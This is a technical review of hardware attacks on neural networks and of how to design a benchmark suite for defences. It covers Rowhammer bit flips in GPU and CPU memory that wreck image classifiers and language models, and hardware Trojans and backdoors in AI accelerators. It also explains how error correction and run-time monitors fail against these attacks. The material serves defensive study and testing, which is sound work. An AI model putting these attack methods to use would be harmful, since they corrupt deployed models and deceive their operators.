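| Defence A | 90% | 88% | 85% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Defence B | 90% | 62% | 48% | 35% | 20% | 10% |

Defence B scores better than defence A on the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to 10%, with 60 flips to A's 20. A scores better on accuracy after ten flips, with 85% to B's 48%, so it is the better choice against an attacker who can manage only ten flips. Against an attacker who can manage 20, A gives no protection, and B keeps accuracy only slightly above 10%.

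### The price of an exact flip

A simulated attack shows that a damaging set of bits exists and what happens if those bits change. The simulation assumes that the attacker can find the right weights in memory and flip exactly the chosen bits. Velčický and colleagues state this assumption and treat it as the worst case for the defender. The simulations also leave out error-correcting memory.

How much the number of flips matters depends on how the attacker gains access. Galil and colleagues list several routes besides Rowhammer, including compromised firmware and malicious software with full control of the operating system. An attacker with that much control could overwrite whole layers as easily as single bits, and would limit the changes only to avoid notice. A defence that raises the number of flips needed from 13 to 2,000 is therefore useful mainly against physical methods, where each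 flip takes time and may fail.

Estimates of the time needed to flip bits vary widely. Rakin and colleagues justify their limit of 5,000 flips with an experiment in which 91 flips took about 95 hours on a system with strong protection. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take around seven months. Wang and colleagues estimate that one flip takes tens or even hundreds of seconds. Velčický and colleagues use a rate of 0.31 flips per second, taken from an attack on encryption keys, at which 5,000 flips would take four and a half hours.

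## Bit flips induced in real memory

A simulated attack can flip any bit its search selects, but in physical memory only weak cells flip, and a given cell usually flips in only one direction. Experiments on real hardware therefore measure, rather than assume, how many bits an attacker can flip, where they are, and what happens to a model stored in that memory.

### Eight flips on one graphics card

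In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested four memory banks (blocks that operate independently) in each of three NVIDIA GPUs for about 30 hours per bank, with error correction switched off. The A6000, a workstation card, had eight bit flips, with at least one in each tested bank. Those four banks make up about 1% of its memory. An A100 and a laptop RTX 3080 had no flips.

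The team then tried four of the flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Each flip always hit the same bit position within a weight, but the affected weight varied between attempts. Two flips hit the top exponent bit, and each cut ResNet-50's accuracy from about 80% to below 0.1%. In this format, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.37 becomes about 24,000. The other two hit fraction bits, and neither changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

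These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, though eight attempts were enough for a drop of more than 99% on average. The number format mattered at least as much as the number of attempts. In 32-bit models, none of the flips lined up with the top exponent bit, so flips on the same card did little damage.

### Correcting one flip, detecting two

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. In the usual code, any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored pattern differs from the correct one in one bit and from any other valid pattern in at least three, so the memory controller can repair it. After two flips, the controller can detect the error but can't determine which pattern is correct.

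Three bit flips can leave the stored pattern one bit away from a valid but wrong codeword. The controller then flips a fourth bit to match that codeword, logs a successful correction and returns data with four errors.

On the A6000, the check bits for error correction take up about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3% to 10% on machine-learning benchmarks with error correction on, which helps explain why some operators leave it off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two cloud providers leave it off by default on cards of this type. Error correction would have fixed all eight GPUHammer flips, because each was in a different row.

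### Enough flips to defeat the code

A stronger attack from the same University of Toronto group weakened that reassurance. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four banks on each of four NVIDIA cards, again with error correction off, and ran the older GPUHammer attack on the same cards for comparison:

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per million bits | Pairs of flips within 16 bytes |
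|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 13 | 53 |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 44 | 306 |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 9 | 15 |
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 8 | 13 |

The paper's headline increase of 23,500 times comes from comparing the A5000 with an earlier result on an A6000. Comparisons on the same card show increases of 143 to 2,602 times.

The pairs matter because error correction cannot repair two flips in one block. If $N$ flips land independently among $W$ blocks, the expected number of pairs is about

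$$\frac{N^2}{2W}$$

For the A5000, which has 16.8 million 16-byte blocks in the four banks, this gives 266 pairs, close to the 306 that the team found. For the A6000, it gives 49, and the team found 53. The number of pairs therefore grows with the square of the number of flips. At GPUHammer's 22 flips, the expected number of pairs on the A6000 is less than 0.00001, so error correction looked safe mainly because the attacks were weak.

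Lin and colleagues could turn on error correction only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not allow it. In four banks they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one an hour. They also caused one silent error, a triple flip that the card miscorrected by changing a fourth bit, as theory predicts.

NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, but the team infers that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data. With eight check bits, a code can correct every single flip and detect every double flip in at most 120 bits of data, and 16 bytes contain 128. If the inferred layout is right, some double flips must also escape detection.

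Even a detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset, and programs on the GPU can still read the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before that. The GPUThor experiments show that flips can get past error correction, but they did not include a neural network, so they don't show how much accuracy a model would lose.

GPUBreach had already shown on a real GPU that an attacker can destroy a model's accuracy by changing the code it runs instead of its weights. On an A6000 with error correction off, Lin, Yan and colleagues used bit flips in the GPU's page tables to gain access to the rest of its memory. They then altered a single branch in NVIDIA's linear-algebra library, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%.

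### Damage in the smallest tensors

Research on attacks on model parameters has concentrated on weights, which make up nearly all the stored bits. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, studied the small tensors that quantisation leaves at high precision. In image classifiers these are mainly biases, stored as 32-bit integers. In language models they include the normalisation weights, which rescale signals between layers. Earlier work had dismissed these tensors as too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely.

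An integer accelerator adds the bias directly to the running total, so flipping bit $k$ of a bias changes the total by $2^k$, whatever the input. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes the weight by at most 128, so with signed 8-bit inputs the total changes by at most 128 × 128, or $2^{14}$. Flipping any of the top 18 bits of a 32-bit bias changes the total by at least that much.

Across six classifiers, a flip in a typical bias tensor caused a squared change in the logits 65 to 12,000 times as large as a flip in a typical weight tensor. In ResNet-18, the median flip lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points in the high-precision tensors and did not change it in the 8-bit ones.

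Flipping random bits across the whole model would barely reveal this weakness, because the 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the classifiers' parameter bits. After 64 random flips, median accuracy was almost unchanged for five of the six classifiers. A test therefore has to include every stored tensor and report results separately for each kind of tensor.

### Ten models under ideal placement

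CoarseHammer, the attack built on this finding, can use a flip at any bit of the high-precision tensors. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights, gradients or data. Abumandour and colleagues tested the attack on six image and speech classifiers and four language models. They counted a run as successful when accuracy fell to chance, meaning no better than always giving the most common answer.

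CoarseHammer was first tested under ideal placement, in which every selected bit flips. It reduced each classifier to chance-level performance within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and each language model within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips on every model.

Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits did not help, because the targeted tensors stay at high precision. Further training helped only some models. When the owner kept training the classifiers during the attack, accuracy still fell to chance in every run on four of them, in 92% of runs on ResNet-18 and in 44% of runs on ResNet-50.

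### One exact bit or any of a thousand

Ideal placement ignores the scarcity of weak cells, so the team also simulated memory in which few bits can flip. Suppose each bit is flippable with probability $p$, and the attacker has $m$ pages of memory to choose from. The chance that at least one page has a weak cell at one exact position is

$$P_{\text{exact}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

If any of $t$ positions on the page will do, the chance becomes

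$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^{mt}$$

One gibibyte contains 262,144 pages of 4 KiB. If 0.01 bits per million are flippable, the chance of finding one exact bit is about 0.26%. If about 1,130 of the 32,768 bits in a page are acceptable, the chance rises to 94.8%, the lowest value for any of the six classifiers.

The team compared CoarseHammer with three earlier attacks on this simulated memory: the original 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues; DeepHammer, which adapts that search to the bits that can flip; and B3FA, which works with only part of the weights and no data. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs, depending on the classifier, while the other three never did. It also had the highest success rate for every classifier at every higher density of flippable bits tested, up to 10 per million.

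DeepHammer is the most informative comparison for CoarseHammer because the other two attacks choose bits without knowing which can flip, so they were almost certain to fail when so few could. At the two lowest flip rates, DeepHammer flipped more bits than CoarseHammer but did less damage. Its disadvantage depends partly on the strict definition of success. If a 10% relative loss of accuracy counts as success, DeepHammer does better in four of the 24 combinations of classifier and flip rate.

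A rate of 0.01 per million is about 86 flippable bits per gigabyte. GPUHammer's original result corresponds to 16 per gigabyte and GPUThor's results to more than 70,000, so the simulated range is realistic. But the simulation covers only classifiers and assumes that weak cells are scattered evenly and independently.

### A test on a desktop computer

Abumandour and colleagues also ran CoarseHammer on a desktop computer with an Intel processor, up-to-date software and memory with a built-in Rowhammer countermeasure. The models were in the computer's main memory, not on a GPU. The results below are medians for an attacker with 16 vulnerable pages, and the number of flips is the average that landed in the targeted tensors:

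| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25% | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.9 |
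| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% | 67.0 |

The tenth model, the classifier DenseNet121, does not appear in the results for this machine. ResNet-50 was damaged least, but still badly. Fewer than 3% of the classifier runs crashed the program, and none of the language-model runs did, so an operator could not rely on a crash as a warning.

This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, although it comes from a single machine. It applies only to accelerators that keep these tensors in external memory, because biases held in on-chip memory are not exposed to Rowhammer. The team did not test other ways of corrupting on-chip biases.

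### Raising the alarm and restoring the answer

The team tested two defences against CoarseHammer. Ranger, a form of range restriction, clips each layer's outputs to the largest value seen on normal data. It left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six classifiers. In 91% of the layers, Ranger's limits were the ends of the 8-bit range, which the quantised model already enforces. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed above 96% on the other five classifiers.

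DeepDyve runs a smaller checker model beside the main one. When their predictions disagree, it repeats the calculation on the main model, which corrects the error if the fault was temporary. In one test, the checker was half the size of the main model, and an attack flipped 20 bits in each. DeepDyve flagged about 9% of inputs before the attack and more than 96% afterwards. Repeating the calculation did not restore the right answers, because the corrupted parameters were still in memory.

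The paper calls the 96% a false-positive rate, but after an attack most of those alarms are justified. DeepDyve did well here as a detector, since no operator could miss such a jump, but it failed as a recovery method. A test should record separately whether the defence raised an alarm and whether the model gave correct answers afterwards, because a single score would hide one of these results. DeepDyve also assumes that its checker is intact, but this attack deliberately corrupted it, so the experiment does not show how the system performs when only the main model is corrupted.

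Abumandour and colleagues argue that several other defences, including RADAR, HASHTAG and binarised networks, would fail because they protect only the weights, or only the bits that a search would choose. The argument follows from how those defences work, but the team did not test it by running them.

### How much depends on the memory module

Across 40 ordinary DDR4 modules, the earlier Rowhammer tool Blacksmith flipped between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits tested, with a median of 33. GPUs also vary. GPUThor caused no flips on an A10 or a mobile RTX 3080, although their processors belong to the same families as those of the vulnerable cards. These tests covered only 1 GB of memory per card, and Lin and colleagues note that the cards may have different countermeasures that a more sophisticated attack could defeat.

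How safe a card appears also depends on the attack. GPUHammer found almost the same number of flips on the A6000 and the A4000, but GPUThor found three times as many on the A6000. Finding few or no flips is therefore weak evidence that a module is safe.

Uniformly random bit flips are a poor substitute for measured ones. GPUHammer induced eight flips on an A6000, of which seven were in bits 0, 6 or 7 of a byte and six changed a 0 to a 1. Eight flips are too few to establish a pattern, but GPUThor's campaigns produced tens of thousands per card. More than half of those appeared with only one of the four data patterns stored in memory, so the flips also depend on the surrounding data.

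A tester could record the position, direction and repeatability of each bit flip on several memory modules, preferably with real model weights loaded, and replay the same records against every defence. The results should show how the modules differ, because averaging a module that resists bit flips with one that flips easily would misrepresent both.

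## What a shared accelerator suite would need to contain

No open suite appears to cover both hardware Trojans and parameter faults in AI accelerators. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026, two by topic and one each for the accelerators NVDLA and Gemmini, found none. The searches did not cover GitHub or Trust-Hub's website, or include the names FINN and VTA (an accelerator that accompanies the TVM compiler), so a less visible suite could exist.

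*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent verification methods, using accelerators as its main example. It lists reliable ground truth and accelerator-specific abstractions among the problems that existing benchmarks have not solved.

The closest existing projects each cover one part of such a suite. Ahmed and colleagues cite an attack by Bhuekar on designs generated with Gemmini, in which hidden instructions trigger changes to individual parameter bits. This combines a hardware Trojan with parameter faults, but it is only one attack. *Multi-Partner Project* (Sotiropoulos, Frombach and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of 480 FPGA designs with 17,519 labelled modules, balanced between benign and malicious. The malicious modules waste power to disturb other users of the same chip, which is a different threat from a Trojan inside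 an accelerator.

Parts of a specification already exist. Krieg set rules for a valid Trojan, Black and Okun chose which design languages to accept, and Popryho and colleagues worked out how to label very large netlists. No source specifies which accelerators to use, which harmless changes to include or how to check the effect on a model. Anyone designing a suite has to infer those parts from how existing tests have failed.

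### Three open hosts

A host accelerator should be open to inspection, run real models and finish a test in reasonable time. NVDLA, Gemmini and FINN each do this in part:

| | NVDLA | Gemmini | FINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Separate units for convolution, pooling and other steps | Systolic array that all layers share | Dedicated hardware for each layer |
| Number formats | 8-bit integers; the full version adds 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers in published fault tests | Very low precision; binary in FINN-Tro |
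| Licence | NVIDIA's own open licence | BSD | BSD |
| Main tools | NVIDIA's compiler and virtual platform | Chipyard design framework, Verilator simulator | FINN compiler, AMD's commercial synthesis tools |
| Cost of a run | ResNet-50: 110 million clock cycles (small version) or 27 million (full) | First layer of ResNet-50: 76 minutes of full-chip simulation | One MNIST image every 136 cycles, one CIFAR-10 image every 50,000 |

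*Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (Kumar, Kumar M and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small version of NVDLA took up 74,575 lookup tables, about 27% of the total on the FPGA board used. The PYNQ-Z1 board used for FINN-Tro has only about 53,000, so a laboratory would need a larger board for NVDLA. The full version did not fit on the board used in the 2025 paper.

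If an RTL simulator runs an assumed 1,000 cycles per second, one ResNet-50 image on the small NVDLA would take about 31 hours to simulate, while all 10,000 MNIST test images on the FINN accelerator would take 23 minutes. On an FPGA at 100 MHz, the small NVDLA needs only 1.1 seconds per ResNet-50 image. A suite that uses the small NVDLA as a host therefore needs an FPGA version for measuring accuracy, and can use simulation only for short, targeted checks.

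NVDLA's software is also hard to use. Its compiler needs calibration tables to convert a model to 8-bit integers, and NVIDIA doesn't supply them. Kumar and colleagues could therefore run only a few models on the small version. The official release includes configuration files for basic hardware tests but doesn't explain how to make them for other networks, so the team wrote scripts to generate them.

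FINN and Gemmini look like the best starting pair. FINN can run a whole test set with little compute and already has a Trojan with measured effects. Gemmini has the repeated processing elements that FINN lacks, and a fast tool for injecting faults in RTL. NVDLA is worth adding later because it came from a chip company and has more varied control logic. VTA could follow if its maintainers or users contribute cases.

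### Clean does not mean secure

In simulation, Hasan and colleagues sent 31 requests to the NVDLA module that forwards configuration requests to the other units. The module accepted all of them, and 30 reached the units they addressed without any check of the sender's privileges. The remaining request used an address that belongs to no unit. The module couldn't have checked privileges because the request format has no field for them.

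This is the original design, without a Trojan. Hasan and colleagues limit their finding to one module, because the surrounding chip may block untrusted senders before their requests arrive. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report a similar discovery in a systolic array, where they used a formal proof to trace a timing leak to a power-saving optimisation.

If a security tool flags a real weakness in an original design, a suite that labels every original design "clean" would score the alarm as false. The suite should therefore use "clean" to mean only that nobody has added a Trojan, list each host's known weaknesses, and score alarms on those weaknesses separately.

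### Changes that should not raise an alarm

The restructured circuits of *The Seeker's Dilemma*, which are on GitHub, are a model for testing whether a detector can tell a harmless change from a Trojan. For accelerators, a set of harmless changes could include:

- the same source code, synthesised and placed several times with different settings
- different amounts of parallel hardware for the same layer
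- renamed signals and reordered code
- legitimate additions, such as debugging counters and fault monitors

The last item would be the hardest for a detector. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that adds counters, a controller and a memory to the accelerator to record statistics about each layer's outputs. This increases the accelerator's area by less than 4%. FINN-Tro's trigger is also a counter beside a layer's output, so a detector that treats every unexpected counter as malicious would flag both the defence and the attack.

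Popryho and colleagues insert Trojan-like patterns into netlists. Each pattern has a trigger and a payload, but the payload passes signals through unchanged. Flagging one counts as a success in a test of structural detectors, but would count as an error in a test of false alarms because the circuit does no harm. A suite needs a third label for such circuits, "suspicious but harmless", to keep them separate from both the Trojans and the ordinary clean designs.

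### Models from digits to language

The smallest models should be ones with published results, such as the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in FINN-Tro. Larger image classifiers, a vision transformer and at least one language model would show whether a defence still works outside small convolutional networks.

A shared suite should include language models as well as image classifiers, because a defence that works well on vision models may work less well on language models. BARE-AI, for example, detects bit flips from changes in each layer's outputs, then tries to repair the damaged weights. Rahaman and colleagues report that its detection accuracy was up to 98% on vision models but between 74% and 95% on language models. Repair restored nearly all the accuracy of the vision models but only part of it for the language models.

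Simulating a whole language model in RTL is impractical, so a suite would initially use language models to test parameter faults, which requires only the stored model. For circuit faults and Trojans, the suite could follow ENFOR-SA and simulate only the affected tile in RTL.

The suite should also include object detection, because some payloads have no equivalent in a classifier. Ahmed and colleagues cite ShrinkBox, a Trojan that alters the boxes a network draws around objects, so that a driving system misjudges their distance even when their labels are correct.

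Each entry should include the exact model file or its cryptographic hash, the number format and the list of test inputs, because a model's name isn't enough to identify it. For example, the file that Kumar and colleagues call ResNet-18 is about 0.8 MB. At four bytes per weight, which matches the size of their ResNet-50 file, it holds around 200,000 weights, while the usual ResNet-18 has 11 million.

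### Choosing Trojan cases

Three choices define most Trojans in an accelerator:

- **Component:** weight loading, on-chip buffer, multiply-accumulate units, activation and pooling, output layer, instruction control or configuration interface.
- **Trigger:** an input pattern, an inference count, an internal data value, a control sequence or none (always on).
- **Payload:** replacing weights, changing results, leaking data, stopping the accelerator or slowing it down.

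Each host has 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 combinations of component, trigger and payload, though some make little sense. A smaller set can still cover every pair of component and trigger, component and payload, and trigger and payload. It needs at least 35 cases, because there are 35 pairs of component and trigger. Such a set would be enough to reveal, for example, that a detector finds counter triggers only in the output layer.

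Published demonstrations would fill only a few of the 35 places. The weight-loading path and the output layer have well-measured examples, but nobody seems to have published a comparable Trojan for the configuration interface that Hasan and colleagues examined. New entries should first fill such gaps rather than add more variants of existing attacks.

The designs in a suite should also vary in size. Popryho and colleagues tested three detectors on seven netlists with up to 9.7 million connections. HW2VEC could not process the four largest, and NetVGE processed them but reached only 49% to 70% accuracy. A suite could provide each Trojan in a single module, in the compute array and in the whole accelerator. It could also record failures to process a design separately from missed Trojans.

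### Random, searched and measured faults

Parameter-fault cases need a common file format that records the tensor, the position within it, the bit, the direction of the change and the time of each fault. Existing injection tools could then replay the same faults against every defence. The possible targets must include scale factors, biases and normalisation weights as well as the main weights.

*Random faults* represent accidents. The suite should publish the rule for sampling these faults and the resulting list, which should include bursts and flips in neighbouring bits as well as isolated flips. Rahaman and colleagues include bursts and neighbouring flips in their threat model because they can get past simple error-correcting codes.

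*Searched faults* represent an attacker who knows the model. A fixed list of these faults lets two laboratories check that they get the same result, but it can't test a new defence properly, because the attacker would search again with that defence in place. The suite must therefore include the search program and a stated budget.

*Measured faults* are bit flips observed in real memory. Each record should identify the memory module, the attack and the data stored during the test, and state whether the flip recurred.

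### Cases split between model and hardware

HAMLOCK does harm only when an altered model runs on an infected accelerator, so one pair of files is not enough for a test. The suite needs all four combinations:

| | Clean accelerator | Infected accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Normal predictions | Normal predictions expected |
| Altered model | At most 0.6% of trigger images get the attacker's class | 93–100% of trigger images get the attacker's class |

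The labels should record separately whether the model has been altered and whether the accelerator is infected. A model scanner is right to flag an altered model even if the accelerator is clean, and a netlist scanner is right to flag an infected accelerator whatever model it runs. With a single label for the whole system, one of these scanners would lose points for a correct answer. Bhuekar's attack on Gemmini would also need two labels, one for the hidden circuitry and one for the parameters it changes.

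### One complete entry

The example below is based on a version of FINN-Tro. Information marked "published" comes from Ahmed and colleagues, and information marked "inferred" is what a suite would have to add.

| Field | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | FINN-MNIST-COUNTER-01, version 1.0 | Inferred |
| Host version | FINN 0.10.1; PYNQ-Z1 board at 100 MHz; same hardware settings as the clean build | Published |
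| Model and data | MNIST classifier with layers of 256, 256 and 10 outputs; binary quantisation throughout | Published |
| Threat model | The attacker controls part of the compiler but has neither the user's model nor the training data | Published |
| Trigger | Inference count; stays active once reached. Variant A: 5 images. Variant B: 1,000,000 images | A published, B inferred |
| Payload | Raises the score of class 3 | Published |
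| What the defender may see | Design test: generated source code and netlist. Board test: inputs, predictions, timing and power. No access to the labels or the trigger count in either | Inferred |
| Expected behaviour | Same output as the clean build before activation; class 3 for every image afterwards | Published |
| Testbench | One run stops before activation and another continues past it, without resetting the design between images | Inferred |
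| Label location | The last layer's matrix unit, with file, line numbers and corresponding gates | Unit published, rest inferred |
| Measured effect | Variant A: accuracy falls from 92.96% to 10.12%. Variant B: not yet measured | Published for A |
| Overhead | At most 6.71% more lookup tables across the published MNIST versions; the entry must give its own figure | Published maximum |

Variant A is useful for quickly confirming that the payload works, but any ordinary accuracy test would expose it. Variant B is the one to use for testing detection, because it stays dormant through a test of 10,000 images. It activates after about 1.4 seconds at full speed on the board, but reaching the same point in RTL simulation at 1,000 cycles per second would take 38 hours. A simulation testbench could instead start with the counter just below its limit, provided that somebody also runs the full count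 on a board.

A reviewer can check the published accuracy by arithmetic. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,010 show the digit 3, so an accelerator that always outputs "3" would be right on 10.10% of them. The four images processed before activation could add up to 0.04 percentage points, so the measured 10.12% is consistent with the stated payload.

Black and Okun considered labels that record where a flaw begins, where it takes effect and the path between the two, perhaps in a version of SARIF, a standard file format for reporting software errors. They had not settled on a format by 2024. Such labels would suit Trojans well, because a Trojan's trigger and payload may be far apart.

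### The acceptance test

The four properties that Krieg requires of a Trojan also apply to Trojans in accelerators, but each needs a separate version for parameter faults. A fifth property, added here by inference, concerns the model's predictions.

| Property | Trojan entry | Parameter-fault entry |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | With the trigger inactive, clean and infected versions give identical logits before and after synthesis | The stated bits exist in the exact model file and have the stated starting values |
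| Maliciousness | The testbench activates the payload using only the access in the threat model | The chosen flips do more harm than the same number of random ones |
| Stealthiness | No unexplained ports or files; the trigger stays inactive on ordinary inputs | Predictions outside the attacker's target stay normal, if the entry claims this |
| Persistence | The Trojan is still present after synthesis, placement and routing | The change remains after quantisation, loading and any error correction |
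| Effect on inference | The measured effect on the named model matches the stated one | Same |

A Trojan entry passes only if all five are true:

$$\text{Accepted} = C \land M \land S \land P \land I$$

Here $I$ stands for the effect on inference, which an entry may state as "none". For a Trojan that leaks weights, the reviewer should confirm that predictions do not change and measure the leak by other means. Random-fault entries represent accidents, so they need not be malicious or stealthy.

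Some real attacks would fail the strict correctness check. The Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, for example, may shift the logits slightly even on ordinary images. The suite should still include such realistic cases. The entry could state how much the logits and accuracy change on ordinary images, and the reviewer would check those figures.

Krieg's persistence check stops at RTL synthesis, so an accelerator suite should repeat the check for each supported tool and chip. Persistence matters for parameter faults too. When Warnecke and colleagues tried a floating-point attack, quantisation increased the number of changed weights from two to 43,739.

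When the trigger depends on the input, the stealthiness check has the same limit as a random fault campaign: after 10,000 images without an activation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, an accelerator that processes 1,995 images per second, or 172 million a day, could activate the trigger more than 50,000 times a day. An entry that claims a much rarer trigger needs an argument from the circuit's logic as well as a test run.

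### Versions, tools and licences

A score is meaningful only for a particular version of the suite, because a different score on another version could reflect a change in the detector or in the test. Hasan and colleagues cite line numbers from one public snapshot of NVDLA, and those numbers could shift with the next edit. Each entry should name the host snapshot and tool versions, and the maintainers should keep old releases available when they correct a label.

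A shared suite would need to document the libraries of standard logic gates behind its netlists. Whitten and colleagues found that Trust-Hub's distribution does not do this for the netlists they used. Krieg had to write his own models of a commercial vendor's gates before his open-source tools could read Trust-Hub's gate-level designs.

A suite that used only open tools would be easier to reproduce but would limit what testers could do. FINN needs AMD's tools to produce an FPGA design, and Popryho and colleagues use Synopsys tools for synthesis and checking. Sotiropoulos and colleagues tried two open formal tools, SILVER and PROVER, which check whether a circuit leaks secrets through its power consumption. Neither had the capacity to check a protected multiplier with 5-bit inputs, and accelerators commonly use 8 bits.

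A reasonable compromise is to require open tools for simulation and basic acceptance, and to distribute the outputs of commercial tools where their licences allow it. Users without a licence could then test a netlist detector but not rebuild the netlist.

The designs' licences need equal care. NVIDIA's terms for NVDLA differ from the BSD terms of Gemmini and FINN, and a repository's terms can change between versions. Black and Okun planned to document the rights to use each design in their collection. They also warned that online resources disappear when people change jobs or funding ends, so a suite should keep its own copies if the licences permit.

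### Open release and its risks

Krieg worries that researchers who publish possible attacks show real attackers how to carry them out, but he considers it a more severe problem that defences rest on assumptions, since no real hardware Trojan attack had been reported when he wrote. If nobody can check those assumptions, the defences may be useless. His own audit supports openness, because he could find the defects in Trust-Hub only by downloading and running its files.

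Public data for testing Trojan detection can also help attackers design stealthier Trojans. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues released a public dataset for detecting Trojans in manufactured chips. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used it to study how the choice of standard logic gates affects detection. They found clear differences between manufacturing processes and exploited them to design stealthier Trojans, including a backdoor in a RISC-V processor.

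Defenders also learned from the same study which processes are most exposed, and the study does not show that criminals or governments have used the dataset. The damage from releasing a finished example also depends on how much it helps an attacker. Krieg's attacker is already a highly skilled engineer with access to the supply chain, and would still have to adapt a Trojan from a research accelerator to a commercial product. An automatic insertion tool that works on any design would save that attacker more effort, so it deserves stricter control than a fixed set of infected circuits.

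Popryho and colleagues publish patterns with harmless payloads as a safer substitute. Their equivalence check compares the modified and original circuits with the trigger held inactive, so a real dormant Trojan could also pass it. The safety of these patterns therefore depends on the payload templates. Because the payloads are harmless, the patterns can be used to test whether a detector flags suspicious structure, but not whether a functional test catches a wrong prediction or a recovery method restores the right one.

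Different parts of the suite therefore call for different access:

| Portion | Suitable contents | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Clean hosts, harmless changes, random faults, already published Trojans, acceptance scripts | Anyone can find errors and reproduce results | Developers can tune defences to it |
| Restricted to vetted researchers | New working Trojans, general insertion tools, methods for inducing flips in memory | Realistic tests with less risk of misuse | Fewer people can check it, and files may leak |
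| Hidden | Unseen Trojans and fault lists that run only on the maintainers' computers | Developers can't prepare for individual cases | Outsiders can't correct a wrong label |

The public portion should be the largest. Papers have already described many of the relevant attacks, so withholding copies of them would protect little and would prevent audits like Krieg's. Krieg also recommends that some benchmarks be black boxes, which supports keeping a smaller portion hidden.

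Hidden entries need an independent reviewer, since a broken trigger or wrong label could otherwise distort scores for years. The maintainers could also regularly move some hidden entries to the public or restricted portion, depending on their contents, and replace them with new ones. Other researchers could then check the old results.

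## How to compare defences fairly

Teams can use the same test cases and still produce scores that aren't comparable. One team may give its detector the clean version of every design, another may let its attacker search ten times as long, and a third may leave out the designs that crashed its software. A comparison protocol settles these choices before anyone sees a result. Researchers have not agreed on a protocol for accelerators, but past tests suggest what its rules should be.

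### Classes of defence

A defence should compete only with others that face the same problem. What the defender can see comes first, because it also determines what counts as one test case:

| Class | What the defender sees | Possible clean counterpart | One test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code inspection | RTL | Original RTL | A design |
| Netlist inspection | Gates and connections | Original netlist | A design |
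| Chip testing | Outputs, power and timing of a finished chip | A trusted chip, or a simulation of the original design | A chip |
| Protection during operation | Weights as they load, internal signals, outputs | A trusted copy or hash of the model | A run of the system |

Each class then needs separate results for defenders with and without a clean counterpart. *The Seeker's Dilemma* instead scores three detection tools on the same metric, although two of them (RL_HT_DETECT and DETERRENT) compare a circuit's outputs with those of a clean version. These two can't raise false alarms, because restructuring a clean circuit doesn't change its outputs. The third tool, HW2VEC, uses only the netlist. RL_HT_DETECT gets the highest score, and the paper concludes that an engineer can trust it more. That advice doesn't help a buyer without a clean circuit, who can use only HW2VEC.

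The protocol must also state what the attacker knows and can change. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects the high bits of a model's most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code. It stores the code's check bits in the low bits of less sensitive layers, so the protection needs no extra memory. With up to 12% of bits flipped, accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal. However, the fault model flips bits in the protected layers but not in the layers that hold the check bits. An attacker who can reach the whole model could corrupt the check bits too, so this result should not be listed beside results against such an attacker.

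The threat model for BARE-AI, by Rahaman and colleagues, covers only flips in the stored weights, including those caused by Rowhammer, voltage glitches and lasers, in memory on or off the chip. The paper argues separately that the monitor is not exposed in the same way. A class should require every team either to let the attacker tamper with the defence's own data and circuits or to show what prevents it.

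### Why scanners and monitors need separate tables

A netlist scanner examines a design once, before manufacture, while a run-time monitor keeps checking for as long as the accelerator is in use. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) tested a run-time checker on 10,000 runs with an active Trojan and 10,000 without. A miss in that test is one run in which an active Trojan raised no alarm, and the checker may catch the same Trojan in a later run, whereas a design with a Trojan that the scanner misses goes on to be manufactured.

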